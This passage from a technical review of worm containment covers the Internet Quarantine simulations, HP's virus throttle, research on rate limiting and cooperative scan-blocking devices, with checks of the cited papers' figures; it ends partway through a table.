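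An automatic defence would still have to choose the right traffic to block. This was easy with Slammer, but a program that blocked port 80 or port 53 within seconds could itself have caused a widespread outage. Moore and colleagues recommended that critical networks share out their capacity so that a few machines cannot use all of it. Such a limit works without identifying a worm or choosing which traffic to block. Researchers later tested a related limit, which slows a machine's connections to new addresses, against Slammer in a laboratory.

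## How fast containment would have to be: the Internet Quarantine simulations

People responded too slowly to limit either Code Red's first outbreak or Slammer's, but the two outbreaks alone do not show how fast a response would have to be. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm modelled on Code Red to work out how soon any containment system would have to act and how much of the Internet it would have to cover. They did not propose a detector or filter of their own.

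### How the simulations worked

The simulator placed 360,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Code Red infected, among the 2^32 Internet addresses. Each infected machine probed random addresses, normally 10 a second, and any probe that reached an uninfected vulnerable machine infected it at once. The simulations varied the reaction time R, the containment strategy (address blacklisting or content filtering), and the deployment, meaning which networks took part.

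In the simplest runs, all machines took part and received each warning simultaneously. As in the earlier formulas, R was measured from each machine's own infection under blacklisting and from the first infection under content filtering.

Because luck early in an outbreak matters so much, the researchers ran each setting at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile, the level that only one run in twenty exceeded. They counted infections after 24 hours because they estimated that skilled people would need at least that long to develop and distribute a way of cleaning the infected machines. The automatic defence had to hold the worm back until then. They called a defence completely effective if the worm infected no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines in that time.

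### Twenty minutes or two hours

Against a worm as fast as Code Red, blacklisting was completely effective with any reaction time below 20 minutes. This limit is the epidemic threshold, 1/β. With 10 probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines,

β = 10 × 360,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.00084 per second,

and 1/β is about 1,190 seconds, or just under 20 minutes.

Moore and colleagues found that infections rose steeply beyond the threshold, between reaction times of 20 and 30 minutes. With a two-hour delay, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day. They added that any delay over 20 minutes would let the worm infect them all, given unlimited time.

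This last claim goes too far, even by the rules of their own simulation. A blacklisted machine stays blocked, so it sends only rR useful probes in total, where r is its probe rate. If the worm ends up with a share z of the vulnerable machines, the chance that any one of them escapes all those probes is e^(−βRz), and therefore

z = 1 − e^(−βRz).

If blacklisting is delayed by 25 minutes, the final share of machines infected is 38 percent. The share rises to 59 percent at 30 minutes, 80 percent at 40 and 94 percent at an hour, so even a late blacklist saves some machines.

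Content filtering was completely effective with a reaction time of up to two hours, six times as long. A worm spreading at this speed from one machine takes an average of 2 hours and 43 minutes to infect 1 percent of the vulnerable machines. The two-hour limit is shorter because it allows for outbreaks that happen to spread faster than average at first, and perhaps because the simulations began with more than one infected machine.

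People would struggle to meet a two-hour deadline. The San Diego campus took six and a half hours to install its filter against Code Red, and in the simulation every machine on the Internet has to meet the deadline. Detection also uses up much of the time. Sellke and colleagues cite a system that could detect a worm like Code Red once it had infected 0.03 percent of the vulnerable machines, or about 108. Starting from one machine, the worm takes 93 minutes on average to infect that many. Defenders would then have less than half an hour to find a pattern, send it out and switch on the filters.

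### Deadlines for faster worms

Moore and colleagues then raised the probe rate. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes to limit the worm to 10 percent of vulnerable machines, while content filtering could take 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to react in about 2 minutes. They concluded that any practical system would need to detect a worm and respond within a minute or two.

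The deadlines are approximate, and the 3-minute deadline for blacklisting looks too long. A worm that probes ten times as fast as Code Red should leave a tenth of the time, or about 2 minutes. With a 3-minute delay, each infected machine would infect about 1.5 others early in the outbreak, and by the equation above the worm would eventually infect 59 percent of the machines. The 18-minute deadline for content filtering fits the growth formula well. A later passage in the study also gives 18 minutes as the deadline for limiting infection to 1 percent, but this is probably a slip, because the two-hour deadline for Code Red scales down to only 12 minutes.

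The same formulas give deadlines for Slammer. Its probe rate implies a contact rate of about 0.07 per second. At that rate, a blacklist would have had to block each machine within about 14 seconds of infection. A content filter would have had to be working everywhere within about 95 seconds to hold the worm to 1 percent, if the outbreak began on one machine. The doubling time that Moore and colleagues measured gives the slightly shorter deadlines already mentioned, about 12 and 80 seconds.

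| Worm | Share of machines infected | Deadline for blacklisting | Deadline for content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 probes a second | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 probes a second | 10% | 3 minutes (2 by the formula) | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 probes a second | 10% | 12 seconds (by the formula) | about 2 minutes |
| Slammer (by the formula) | 1% | 12 to 14 seconds | 80 to 95 seconds |

The Slammer deadlines are for an average outbreak. In about one outbreak in twenty, the worm spreads faster by chance early on and has infected at least three times as many machines as average at any given moment. To handle those outbreaks too, filtering would have to start about 15 seconds sooner.

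Brumley, Liu and colleagues reached similar results in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (2005). They used a higher contact rate for Slammer, 0.093 per second, and put the longest workable delay for blacklisting at about 10 seconds. In their simulations, a blacklist that covered every machine kept infections close to zero with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, but could not stop the worm with a delay of 30 seconds. They pointed out that blacklisting fails if a worm can forge the sender's address on its packets, which is possible with UDP.

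Singh, Estan and colleagues, in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, used the Internet Quarantine results to set targets for programs that write filters automatically. Such a program would have 60 minutes to find a pattern for a worm like Code Red, but well under five minutes, and perhaps only 60 seconds, for one like Slammer. Only a target close to 60 seconds would have helped much against Slammer, which was probing at its full rate after about three minutes.

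### When only some networks take part

These deadlines assume that every machine has the defence. To see what happens when many do not, Moore and colleagues repeated the content-filtering simulations on a map of the Internet taken from a routing table recorded on the day of the Code Red outbreak. The map contained 11,582 autonomous systems, which are networks that manage their own routing and exchange traffic with others. The researchers placed 338,652 of Code Red's actual victims in these networks and assumed that traffic took the shortest route.

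"Internet Quarantine" simulated two kinds of deployment. In one, a random share of the networks filtered traffic to or from their own customers, but not traffic that was only passing through. In the other, the Internet providers with the most connections filtered everything that crossed their networks, including traffic between other networks.

If filters cover a share c of the routes between vulnerable machines, the worm can use only the rest, and its contact rate falls to (1 − c)β. The last column of the table gives the resulting estimated doubling time for a worm like Code Red once the filters are on, assuming the uncovered routes are spread evenly. Without filters, the worm would double about every 15 minutes.

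| Who filters | Routes between networks covered | Routes between vulnerable machines covered | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of customer networks | 50.0% | 56.6% | 34 minutes |
| 75% of customer networks | 75.0% | 74.6% | 58 minutes |
| 10 largest providers | 90.9% | 88.3% | 2 hours |
| 20 largest providers | 97.0% | 95.0% | 5 hours |
| 40 largest providers | 99.1% | 98.2% | 14 hours |
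| 100 largest providers | 99.7% | 98.9% | 22 hours |
| All networks | 100% | 99.3% | 35 hours |

Even with filters in every network, a few routes between machines stay open, presumably because traffic within a network never crosses a filter.

For the worm at Code Red's speed, the researchers set the reaction time to two hours, which had been fast enough with full coverage. When three quarters of the customer networks took part, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Containment at the 20 largest providers limited the infection to a minority of vulnerable machines, and containment at the 40 largest limited it to less than 5 percent.

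The estimated doubling times roughly account for these results. Suppose the worm has infected just under 1 percent of the machines when the filters start, with 22 hours of the day left. With the 20 largest providers filtering, it can double four or five more times and reach about a fifth of the machines. With 40 providers filtering, it doubles less than twice.

Faster worms infected many more machines through gaps in the filtering. With the 100 largest providers filtering, a worm sending 100 probes a second infected 18 percent of the vulnerable machines within a day, even when the filters reacted in under a second. A worm sending 60 probes a second infected 10 percent. These providers could hold a worm to 1 percent only if it sent 30 probes a second or fewer.

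Moore and colleagues attributed the 18 percent to the 0.3 percent of routes that the providers did not cover. That figure counts routes between networks, but the worm travels between machines, and by their own count 1.1 percent of the routes between machines were open. With evenly spread gaps of 0.3 percent, a worm sending 100 probes a second would double about every eight hours, growing from one infected machine to about eight in a day. With gaps of 1.1 percent, it would double about every two hours and reach nearly 2,000 machines, or half a percent, in the same time.

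The simulated result of 18 percent is much higher than half a percent, partly because it is the 95th percentile rather than the average. Another reason is probably that the gaps are uneven. Machines inside one large network can often infect each other without crossing a filter, so the worm can spread through that network quickly once it gets in.

A faster reaction cannot make up for these gaps in coverage, because it only reduces the number of machines already infected when the filters start. How fast the worm grows after that depends on coverage. The worm would spread past 18 percent on the second day unless people had begun to clean and patch machines by then.

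Filters at half of the customer networks, more than 5,000 in all, worked far less well than filters at the 100 largest providers. The customer-network filters could not hold even a worm like Code Red to 10 percent infection, and the fastest worm they could hold to 1 percent sent only 2 probes a second. Large providers also carry other networks' traffic, so filters at the ten largest alone covered more of the routes between vulnerable machines than filters at three quarters of all networks that covered only their own customers.

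It should be easier to get a hundred providers to agree on a defence in advance than several thousand networks. Moore and colleagues still expected the providers to need extensive cooperation, and during Slammer many of them filtered traffic only reluctantly. A mistake by the providers would also be more serious, because if all 100 installed a filter with a bad pattern, it would drop harmless traffic on nearly every route on the Internet.

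Brumley and colleagues argued that owners have a reason to install a filter because, once it is working, it protects the machines behind it however few others take part. Owners have less reason to limit their own machines' outgoing traffic, since that protects only other people's machines. Even if such limits completely stopped infected machines from spreading the worm, installing them on half of all machines would only halve the worm's speed, and installing them on 90 percent would cut it to a tenth.

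### Worms that change their appearance

A polymorphic worm keeps changing its own code. In the extreme case, which Moore and colleagues raise in a footnote, content filtering needs a separate pattern for each infected machine, so it has to respond as quickly as blacklisting.

For a worm like Code Red, the deadline would fall from two hours to 20 minutes, and for one like Slammer, from 80–95 seconds to 12–14 seconds. In practice, content filtering would do worse than blacklisting, because extracting a pattern takes longer than recording an address. If the worm also changed its whole code for every packet, a pattern taken from one packet would not match the next, even if both came from the same machine.

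Singh and colleagues did not know of any worm that disguised every part of each copy. Some worms encrypted each copy differently, but every copy still needed a readable routine to decrypt the rest, and a filter could look for that routine.

Defenders can also write a filter for the flaw instead of the worm. Singh and colleagues describe, for example, a filter that matches any UDP message longer than 100 bytes sent to port 1434, which would catch Slammer however its code was written. Operators could install such a filter before a worm appeared, reducing the reaction time to zero. But somebody has to know about the flaw beforehand, and a rule this broad may also drop legitimate messages.

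### What the simulations leave out

Most of the study's simplifications favour the defender. In the simulations, the detector finds every infected machine and never flags a healthy one, the filter matches only the worm, and warnings reach everyone at once. The results therefore include the infections that a fast response prevents, but not the harm from mistakenly blocking healthy machines or legitimate traffic. A system that reacts within a minute has less time to confirm a detection, so in practice a shorter deadline may mean more false positives.

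Other simplifications favour the worm. In the simulations, nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the first day, and the worm never slows itself by congesting the network. Congestion did slow Slammer considerably, but mostly after it had infected far more than 1 percent of its eventual victims, so the slowdown would have given defenders little extra time to meet the deadlines above.

The model also assumes that worms find their victims by random scanning. A flash worm instead starts with a complete list of targets, which leaves almost no time to react. Staniford and colleagues simulated one that reached most of its targets in about half a second. They put the average time for a packet to cross the Internet at 103 milliseconds, and a warning travels no faster than the worm. They argued that defenders would have to compare observations from several sites to recognise a flash worm, and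 that it would finish spreading before they could do so unless networks deliberately delayed some traffic in case it was malicious.

Brumley and colleagues looked for a defence that would already be working when such a worm arrived. One candidate was to arrange a program's memory differently on each machine, so that attacks relying on exact memory locations would usually fail. They assumed that one attempt in 65,536 would succeed. If every machine had this protection, the contact rate would fall by the same factor, and the 14-second deadline for blacklisting Slammer would become about eleven days.

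A worm could get around the protection by attacking the same machine repeatedly. At Slammer's speed, 65,536 attempts take about 16 seconds. Brumley and colleagues therefore added a rule that makes a machine automatically refuse all further connections from a sender after a set number of failed attempts. With a limit of ten attempts, their formula gives a deadline of about 26 hours instead of eleven days. Each machine applies the rule to the traffic it receives, so it does not have to wait for an outside warning.

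In another simulation, a worm sent probes at Slammer's rate but aimed all of them at known vulnerable machines. Blacklisting and content filtering had little effect on their own, because the worm had spread before they started. The best protection came from varying each machine's memory layout to slow the worm and adding a content filter after 30 seconds.

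## The virus throttle: slowing a machine's connections to new addresses

The deadlines in the Internet Quarantine simulations include the time to warn everyone who has to act. A limit that is always on in each machine needs no warning. Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, England, began designing such a limit, which he called a virus throttle, around the time of Code Red and Nimda, two fast worms of 2001.

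The throttle relies on a difference in how infected and healthy machines make connections. Williamson pointed out in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that a machine spreading a worm connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes connections more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently, as when an office computer collects email from the same server all day. In a 2003 interview with ITBusiness.ca, Williamson put the normal rate of connections to different machines at about one a second, compared with about 400 a second for Nimda and 800 to 1,000 for Slammer. Limiting a machine to one new address a second should therefore greatly slow a fast worm while hardly affecting the user, even if nobody has seen the worm before.

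The throttle limits only a machine's outgoing connections, so it keeps that machine from infecting others but does not keep a worm out of it. Williamson called this approach altruistic and ordinary antivirus software selfish.

### The working set and the delay queue

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version for TCP connections. The throttle intercepts every request to open a connection just before it leaves the machine, and compares the destination with a "working set" of up to five recently contacted addresses.

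1. If the address is in the working set, the request goes out immediately.
2. If the address is new and the working set has room, the request also goes out immediately, and the throttle adds the address to the set.
3. If the address is new and the working set is full, the request joins a delay queue.

Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same address. That address then replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue is empty and the working set is full, the throttle removes the oldest address to make room for a new one. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further attempts to connect.

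A machine can therefore open any number of connections to the five addresses in its working set but can reach only about one new address a second. A version for UDP works the same way, treating each outgoing packet as a connection attempt.

The time the throttle takes to stop a worm follows from these rules. If the worm tries r new addresses a second, r requests join the queue each second and one leaves, so the queue grows by r − 1 a second and reaches 100 after about

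100/(r − 1) seconds.

At 20 new addresses a second, the formula gives 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds with a harmless test worm they had built to scan at any chosen rate. They also infected a machine with Nimda and tested the UDP version of the throttle against Slammer. The table compares their measurements with the formula.

| Worm | New addresses a second | Time to stop, by the formula | Time to stop, measured | Connections let through |
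|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.6 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.7 s | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 150 | 0.67 s | 0.21 s | 0 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.50 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The formula works well up to about 100 addresses a second. Above that, the throttle stopped the worms sooner than the formula predicts from their stated rates. To fill the queue in 0.02 seconds, a worm has to send about 5,000 requests a second. An initial burst of requests, well above the worms' average rate, is a more likely explanation than repeated requests. The throttle counts a repeated request for an unanswered connection as a new attempt, but operating systems usually wait a second or more before sending one.

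The scan rates are uncertain. Twycross and Williamson give Nimda's as 120 connections a second in their table and about 200 in their text, but the 400 a second that Williamson mentioned in the interview best fits the measured stopping time of 0.25 seconds. For Slammer, the average of 4,000 probes a second that Moore and colleagues found on the Internet fits the stopping time of 0.02 seconds much better than 850 does. Whatever the true rates, the throttle stopped both worms in well under a second and let through at most one connection.

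### How much the limit achieves

If every machine had a throttle, blocking a machine when its queue reached 100 requests would end almost any outbreak of a randomly scanning worm. An infected machine that tries r new addresses a second reaches about 100/(r − 1) of them, at one a second, before its queue fills. A worm like Code Red dies out if each infected machine reaches fewer addresses than the limit of 11,930 scans that Sellke and colleagues calculated. At 20 new addresses a second, a worm would reach about five before the block, and at two a second it would reach about 100. To keep spreading, it would have to stay below about 1.01 new addresses a second.

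Even without the block, the one-a-second limit would give people much more time to respond. An infected machine trying one random address a second needs an average of 3.3 hours to find its first victim among 360,000 vulnerable machines. Blacklisting has to catch each infected machine within that time, so the limit would extend its deadline from 20 minutes to 3.3 hours for a worm like Code Red. For a worm like Slammer, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, the deadline would go from about 14 seconds to 16 hours. An administrator could get an alert and unplug the machine the same afternoon, and that would be fast enough.

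### Delaying instead of blocking

An automatic defence will sometimes act against a healthy machine, but a throttle usually causes only a short delay. Suppose a web page loads pictures from ten servers that the user's machine has not contacted recently, and the working set has room for one more address. The first connection opens immediately and the others follow at one a second, so the last picture arrives about nine seconds late. The queue is then empty, and nobody has to unblock the machine. A defence that blocked the machine at the first burst of new connections would have cut the user off until somebody checked the alarm.

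Williamson told ITBusiness.ca that it is very difficult to let computers decide what to turn off, and that nobody wants antivirus software to shut down the payroll system. The throttle was meant to contain a problem automatically and leave the cleanup and the final decisions to a person. It would send an alert naming the program responsible and prompt that person to choose a response.

The block at 100 requests is an exception to this gentle approach. Twycross and Williamson chose the number after watching a range of users, whose queues rarely held more than a handful of requests. But a harmless program that tries 20 new addresses a second for six seconds would also trigger the block. An attacker could trigger it deliberately. Weaver and colleagues warned that a malicious web page or email could make an uninfected machine send a flood of requests to servers that do not exist. On a throttled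 machine, this would fill the queue and cut off the user.

### Nimda on sixteen machines

To see how throttles affect an outbreak, Twycross and Williamson built an isolated network of 16 machines running a version of Windows that Nimda could infect. They released the worm on one machine and recorded when each of the others caught it. They varied the share of machines with a throttle and ran each experiment ten times.

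Without throttles, Nimda infected all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached only about half of the machines in the same time and had still not infected all of them after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm did not spread.

With a quarter or half of the machines throttled, the results are worse than the simple model predicts. If half of the machines cannot pass the worm on, the contact rate should halve and the outbreak should take about twice as long. The network was so small that the few unthrottled machines may have found all the others by themselves. A throttled machine is as easy to infect as any other, so a single unthrottled copy of the worm can eventually reach the whole network.

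The worm's traffic fell much more steadily as more machines had throttles. Throttling a quarter of the machines cut traffic by about 25 percent, throttling half cut it by more than half, and throttling three quarters left about a tenth of it. Partial coverage could therefore have been useful against a worm like Slammer, which did its harm through the traffic it sent, even if it had prevented few infections.

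### Ordinary traffic

Twycross and Williamson also tested whether the throttle disrupted legitimate traffic. They installed it on several researchers' machines and received no complaints. They then recorded traffic from machines on HP's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle. Most connections passed without delay, and the throttle did not flag any of the traffic as a worm. They described these results as preliminary, and all of them came from HP, which had developed the throttle.

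Weaver and colleagues tested Williamson's algorithm on 72 minutes of traffic from a Friday afternoon at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where about 6,000 machines shared one Internet connection. They gave each machine a working set of eight addresses instead of five, which made delays somewhat less likely. Then they checked by hand every machine whose queue reached 15 requests, enough to make a user wait 15 seconds.

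| Machine | Longest queue |
|---|---|
| Three name servers | 11,395, 8,772 and 3,416 |
| Mail server | 23 |
| Machine making bursts of name lookups | 19 |
| Three machines browsing the web | 18, 17 and 15 |

Only eight machines reached that level, and five of them would just have been slow for a while. The three name servers are a much more serious problem. To look up names for its users, a name server may have to contact many other servers. At one new address a second, a queue of 11,395 requests would take more than three hours to clear. With a limit of 100, the throttle would have blocked all three name servers, and the machines that depended on them would soon have had trouble reaching websites.

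Weaver and colleagues concluded that a site would have to exempt its name servers and its main mail server, and noted that Williamson had not designed the algorithm for servers. But a worm that infected an exempt server could scan from it at full speed, and both Code Red and Slammer attacked server software. The test also covered only traffic between the laboratory and the Internet, so it could not measure how often the throttle would delay connections to printers, file servers and other machines inside the laboratory.

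To find a better way to tell infected machines from busy but healthy ones, Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005), in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms*, compared several kinds of rate limiting on recorded traffic from a sizable network, including traffic from real worm attacks. Limits based on name lookups made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics. People and ordinary programs usually start from a name, such as a website's, and look up its address before they connect. A worm that picks random numbers as addresses has no need for a lookup. A limiter can therefore slow only the connections that don't follow one. This should spare most web browsing, however many new sites the user visits, but a worm that chose its targets by name would get past it.

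Zeng, Hu and colleagues objected to setting a single limit for a whole machine and proposed a separate limit for each running program. A single limit high enough for the busiest program may be too high to contain a worm, and a lower one disrupts that program. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines a limit on connections with a statistical test for scanning. The test can distinguish a worm from a healthy machine that is busy because most of a scanning worm's connection attempts fail, whereas most of a healthy machine's succeed.

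### Limits on machines and in the backbone

The experiment with 16 machines was too small to show what partial coverage would do across the Internet. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2004) studied this with equations and simulations in *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms*, comparing limits on individual machines, on the routers at the edge of each network, and on backbone routers.

Limits on machines or edge routers slowed the worm only in proportion to the number of machines or routers that had them. A simple calculation shows how little this achieves at first. A worm with 360,000 vulnerable machines that tries 10 addresses a second doubles about every 14 minutes. If half of the machines have a limit of one new address a second, the average rate falls to 5.5 a second and the doubling time rises to 25 minutes. With limits on three quarters of the machines it is 42 minutes, and with limits on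 all of them it is 2.3 hours. (These figures leave out the block at 100 requests.)

Backbone limits worked much better. They slowed the worm about as much as separate limits on every machine whose traffic they covered, even when the model included patching during the outbreak. Moore and colleagues had found the same advantage for content filters. Neither backbone defence can act on a worm spreading inside a single company's network, because that traffic never reaches the backbone.

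Using a model from epidemiology that groups machines into communities, Jamil and Chen found that an outbreak slows exponentially as the share of protected machines rises. This differs from the result for individual machines, possibly because the two studies measure different things. If throttles stop a share c of the machines from spreading the worm, the contact rate falls linearly with c, to (1 − c)β. The number of infections at a time t early in the outbreak is about e^((1 − c)βt), which falls exponentially as c rises.

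Jamil and Chen also found that limiting incoming as well as outgoing traffic was much more effective than limiting outgoing traffic alone. Owners would have more reason to install a limit on incoming traffic, because it gives their own machines some protection.

### Worms that stay under the limit

A worm can evade the throttle by trying no more than one new address a second. At that rate no queue builds up, so the throttle neither slows the worm nor alerts anyone. A worm that scanned the whole Internet this way would spread slowly, with the number of infected machines doubling every 2.3 hours in the example above. But it could spread quickly inside a company by favouring nearby addresses.

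Weaver and colleagues considered a company network with 256 vulnerable machines. A worm that picks addresses from the whole Internet finds one of these machines in only about one of every 17 million attempts. (They print 1 in 2^14, but 256 machines among 2^32 addresses is 1 in 2^24.) But a worm that aims half of its attempts at the company's own addresses still doubles every 8.5 minutes by their estimate, and one that aims all of them there doubles about every four minutes.

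Code Red II already favoured nearby addresses in 2001, so an attacker would only have had to slow such a worm down. The slower worm would still take more than an hour to spread through the company, which might give people enough time to stop it if they knew about it. But the throttle sends an alert only when its queue grows long, and this worm would never create a long queue.

Lowering the throttle's limit would catch slower worms but also make healthy machines wait longer. At one new address a minute, the web page with pictures from ten servers would take nine minutes to load. Weaver and colleagues wanted to hold worms to one scan a minute, so they used a stricter detector based on failed connections.

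A worm could also attack the throttle directly. Weaver and colleagues noted that viruses already disabled antivirus software on the machines they infected, and expected worms to do the same to any program that limited their spread. Twycross and Williamson's experiments could not test this because they ran Windows in a virtual machine on Linux and put the throttle in Linux, out of the worm's reach. A throttle in a network switch is similarly protected. But if it keeps a separate queue for each sender's address, as Twycross and Williamson's program does, a machine that obtains ten addresses can contact ten new machines a second.

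Some worms do not need to scan. An email worm that sends its copies through the victim's usual mail server contacts no new network addresses, so the throttle does not slow it. Williamson designed a separate throttle for outgoing email. For worms that spread through the contact lists of instant-messaging programs, he argued that a throttle would work best on machines with long lists, where it mattered most, because a worm there would be more likely to trigger it. He expected throttling to contain such a worm, not stop it, until slower but more definite defences, such as antivirus signatures, were ready.

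### HP's products

HP announced a commercial version of the throttle in February 2004 and shelved it that August. HP had already used the throttle on its internal network of 247,000 machines, according to IT World Canada's *HP puts choke hold on virus throttling product*. Tony Redmond, HP's chief technology officer, said that the throttle worked well on Linux and on HP's own operating system but needed changes to Windows that HP could not make. Microsoft added a related limit to Windows XP the same year. Redmond also admitted that the throttle was "more difficult to sell" than a companion product that found unpatched machines, because the throttle acted only after a worm had got in.

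Tom Ptacek of the security company Arbor Networks said customers might also hesitate because large companies were wary of managing security software on every machine. But he thought a worm defence had to cover everything to be worth having. The experiment with 16 machines supports that view, since throttles on half of them hardly delayed the worm.

HP revived the product within months. TechNewsWorld's *HP Claims Virus Throttler Snuffs Out Worms* reported that the company's engineers had found a way to run the throttle on Windows through a network driver. Fisher (2005), in *HPs Virus Throttle Aims to Halt Worms Spread*, dated the release to 11 February 2005. HP sold the throttle for its ProLiant servers as part of a $149 add-on, and owners of its ProCurve 5300xl network switches could download a version from its website. CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms* reported HP's claim that the throttle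 typically responded within milliseconds. The laboratory tests support this claim only for the fastest worms, since a worm that tried 20 addresses a second kept running for more than five seconds.

A Linux version followed in August 2005. Internet News' *HP Fights Viruses With Open Source* (2005) reported that the throttle slowed a worm's traffic instead of shutting down the server. HP's guide to this version describes a milder design than the one Twycross and Williamson had tested. It kept the working set of five addresses and still released requests to one new address a second, but it alerted the administrator at 160 waiting requests and held up to 200. When the queue was full, it discarded further requests to new addresses but kept releasing those already waiting, so an infected server could slowly keep trying to infect other machines until somebody responded to the alert.

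HP also told administrators to adjust the throttle to each server by running it for a while with a very long queue, noting the longest queue that normal work produced, and setting the limits from that. In HP's example, the longest queue was 42 requests, and the new maximum was twice that. This reduces the risk of cutting off a busy server, but it takes time on every machine, and administrators have to repeat it when the server's work changes.

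In the switch version, the administrator could set each port to send a notice, slow the suspect machine or block it. HP has since discontinued the 5300xl switches.

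## Scan-blocking devices that warn one another

Weaver and colleagues designed a system to stop worms that could evade the virus throttle by staying under its limit or disabling it. They put the defence in the network's hardware, out of the worms' reach, and made it sensitive enough to catch a machine that scans only slightly faster than once a minute. The devices warned one another, so each block by one device made all the others stricter. In simulation, these warnings limited large outbreaks, but they could also spread false alarms.

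### Counting failed connections

The system divides a company's network into cells and puts a device between each cell and the rest of the network. A cell may hold a single machine or a few hundred. A worm can spread freely within a cell, because that traffic doesn't pass through the device, but it has to get past the device to reach another cell. Weaver and colleagues therefore wanted cells to be as small as a company could afford, with the devices built into the switches that machines plug into.

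Because most of a scanning worm's connection attempts fail, the device tracks each machine's failed connections minus its successful ones. A new attempt adds one to this count, because the device treats it as a failure until a reply arrives. The reply then subtracts two, so a successful connection lowers the count by one overall. Once a minute, the device subtracts one from every count above zero so that occasional failures don't accumulate. If a count reaches a threshold, the device blocks the machine.

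Weaver and colleagues reported that the device could stop a scanning machine after fewer than ten scans. This is true of an idle machine if the threshold is five, but for worm containment they suggested starting with a threshold of ten. The count of a machine with many recent successes can fall as low as −20, and the machine could then make 30 failed attempts before the device blocks it. A worm that scans no more than once a minute never builds up a count, but that limit is sixty times stricter than the throttle's.

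A blocked machine cannot open new connections to other cells, but it can continue existing TCP connections and accept new ones. A web server blocked by mistake could therefore keep serving visitors, but a name server could not, because it usually answers over UDP and the device drops all UDP packets from a blocked machine.

The device has to update its records for every packet, and a gigabit link carrying traffic both ways leaves time for only four memory accesses per packet. Weaver and colleagues used two small tables, one of 1 MB for connections and one of 4 MB for addresses, and let connections that mapped to the same entry share it. They arranged the sharing so that errors would cause missed scans rather than false alarms. In their test the connection table was about 20 percent full, so the device missed about one scan in five. At that rate, an idle machine would make 12 or 13 scans on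 average before its count reached ten.

### False alarms in the laboratory's traffic

Weaver and colleagues tested the detector on the same 72 minutes of Lawrence Berkeley traffic that they used for the throttle. Six of the laboratory's roughly 6,000 machines reached a count above five, and three of those passed ten. None of the six appeared to have a worm. The highest count, 16, came from a machine sending failed name lookups, probably because it was misconfigured. The others were running file-sharing services or checking printers. The three name servers that had overwhelmed the throttle were not among the six, presumably because most of their lookups succeeded.

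A second test used more sensitive settings, which never let failures expire and gave addresses less leeway for a good record. It produced eight further alerts, two of them with counts above ten. The researchers also ran the detector on traffic coming in from the Internet, where more than 470 addresses reached a count of five. They checked about forty of these by hand and found that one was a false alarm and the rest were scanning.

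These results are good, but the recording left out traffic inside the laboratory, and the devices would sit between cells inside a company's network. Weaver and colleagues could not obtain a recording of a large company's internal traffic and did not know of any recent one. Five of the six false alarms came from file sharing or printer monitoring, which are probably much more common inside a network than across its Internet connection. An administrator could exempt those services, but the devices could then not stop a worm that attacked the exempted services.

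### One new victim for each infected machine

Whether an outbreak dies out depends, as with the cap on total scans that Sellke and colleagues studied, on how many victims a machine finds before the block. Weaver and colleagues considered a worm that aims half of its scans inside the company, where one address in five belongs to a vulnerable machine. With ten scans allowed, an infected machine infects

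10 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1

other machine on average, which is exactly the epidemic threshold. (The web version of the paper misprints the share of vulnerable addresses as .02.)

Few networks are so densely populated. The Berkeley laboratory's 6,000 machines were spread over about 131,000 addresses, so even if they all had the same flaw, an infected machine would find only about 0.23 victims in ten such scans. A company can also lower the density of its network. Weaver and colleagues suggested giving 65,536 workstations random addresses from a private range of 16.8 million, which leaves one address in 256 occupied.

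The example counts every scan towards the limit, but in the design a successful TCP connection lowers the count. If one scan in ten finds a victim, the count rises by only 0.8 per scan on average. The machine can then make 12.5 scans and infect 1.25 others. By this calculation, the outbreak starts to grow when about 17 percent of addresses are vulnerable, rather than 20 percent.

Cell size matters much more. Suppose that each cell has 256 addresses and that the worm first infects every vulnerable machine in its own cell, where the device can't detect its scans. Each of those machines can then make ten scans of its own. If half of these go to other cells, the worm can keep spreading even when only about 3 percent of addresses are vulnerable.

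A worm could also get around the counter by obtaining several addresses for one machine, as it could with a throttle in a switch. Or two infected machines on opposite sides of a device could connect to each other on many ports and use these successes to cancel out failed scans. Weaver and colleagues addressed this second problem by ignoring port numbers, so that a pair of machines could be credited with only one success, but the device would then miss a machine trying many ports on a single target.

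### Warnings that lower the threshold

A threshold low enough to stop a worm in a dense network would block many healthy machines on ordinary days. Weaver and colleagues proposed to start with a tolerant threshold and tighten it only when other devices were blocking machines. Each device tells the rest about its blocks. If X blocks are in force elsewhere, a device multiplies its normal threshold T by

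(1 − θ)^X,

where θ is a small number that sets how strongly the devices react.

The simulations modeled a company network of 131,072 addresses divided into 512 cells. The initial threshold was ten, and the worm aimed half of its scans inside the network. The share of vulnerable addresses ranged from about 16 to 30 percent, θ took three nonzero values as well as zero, and each data point was the average of 5,000 runs.

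Suppose a quarter of the addresses, about 33,000 machines, are vulnerable. Each infected machine then infects 1.25 others at first. The outbreak begins to shrink once the threshold falls from ten to eight. The formula gives the number of blocks needed to lower the threshold that far.

| θ | Blocks that lower the threshold from 10 to 8 | Blocks that halve it |
|---|---|---|
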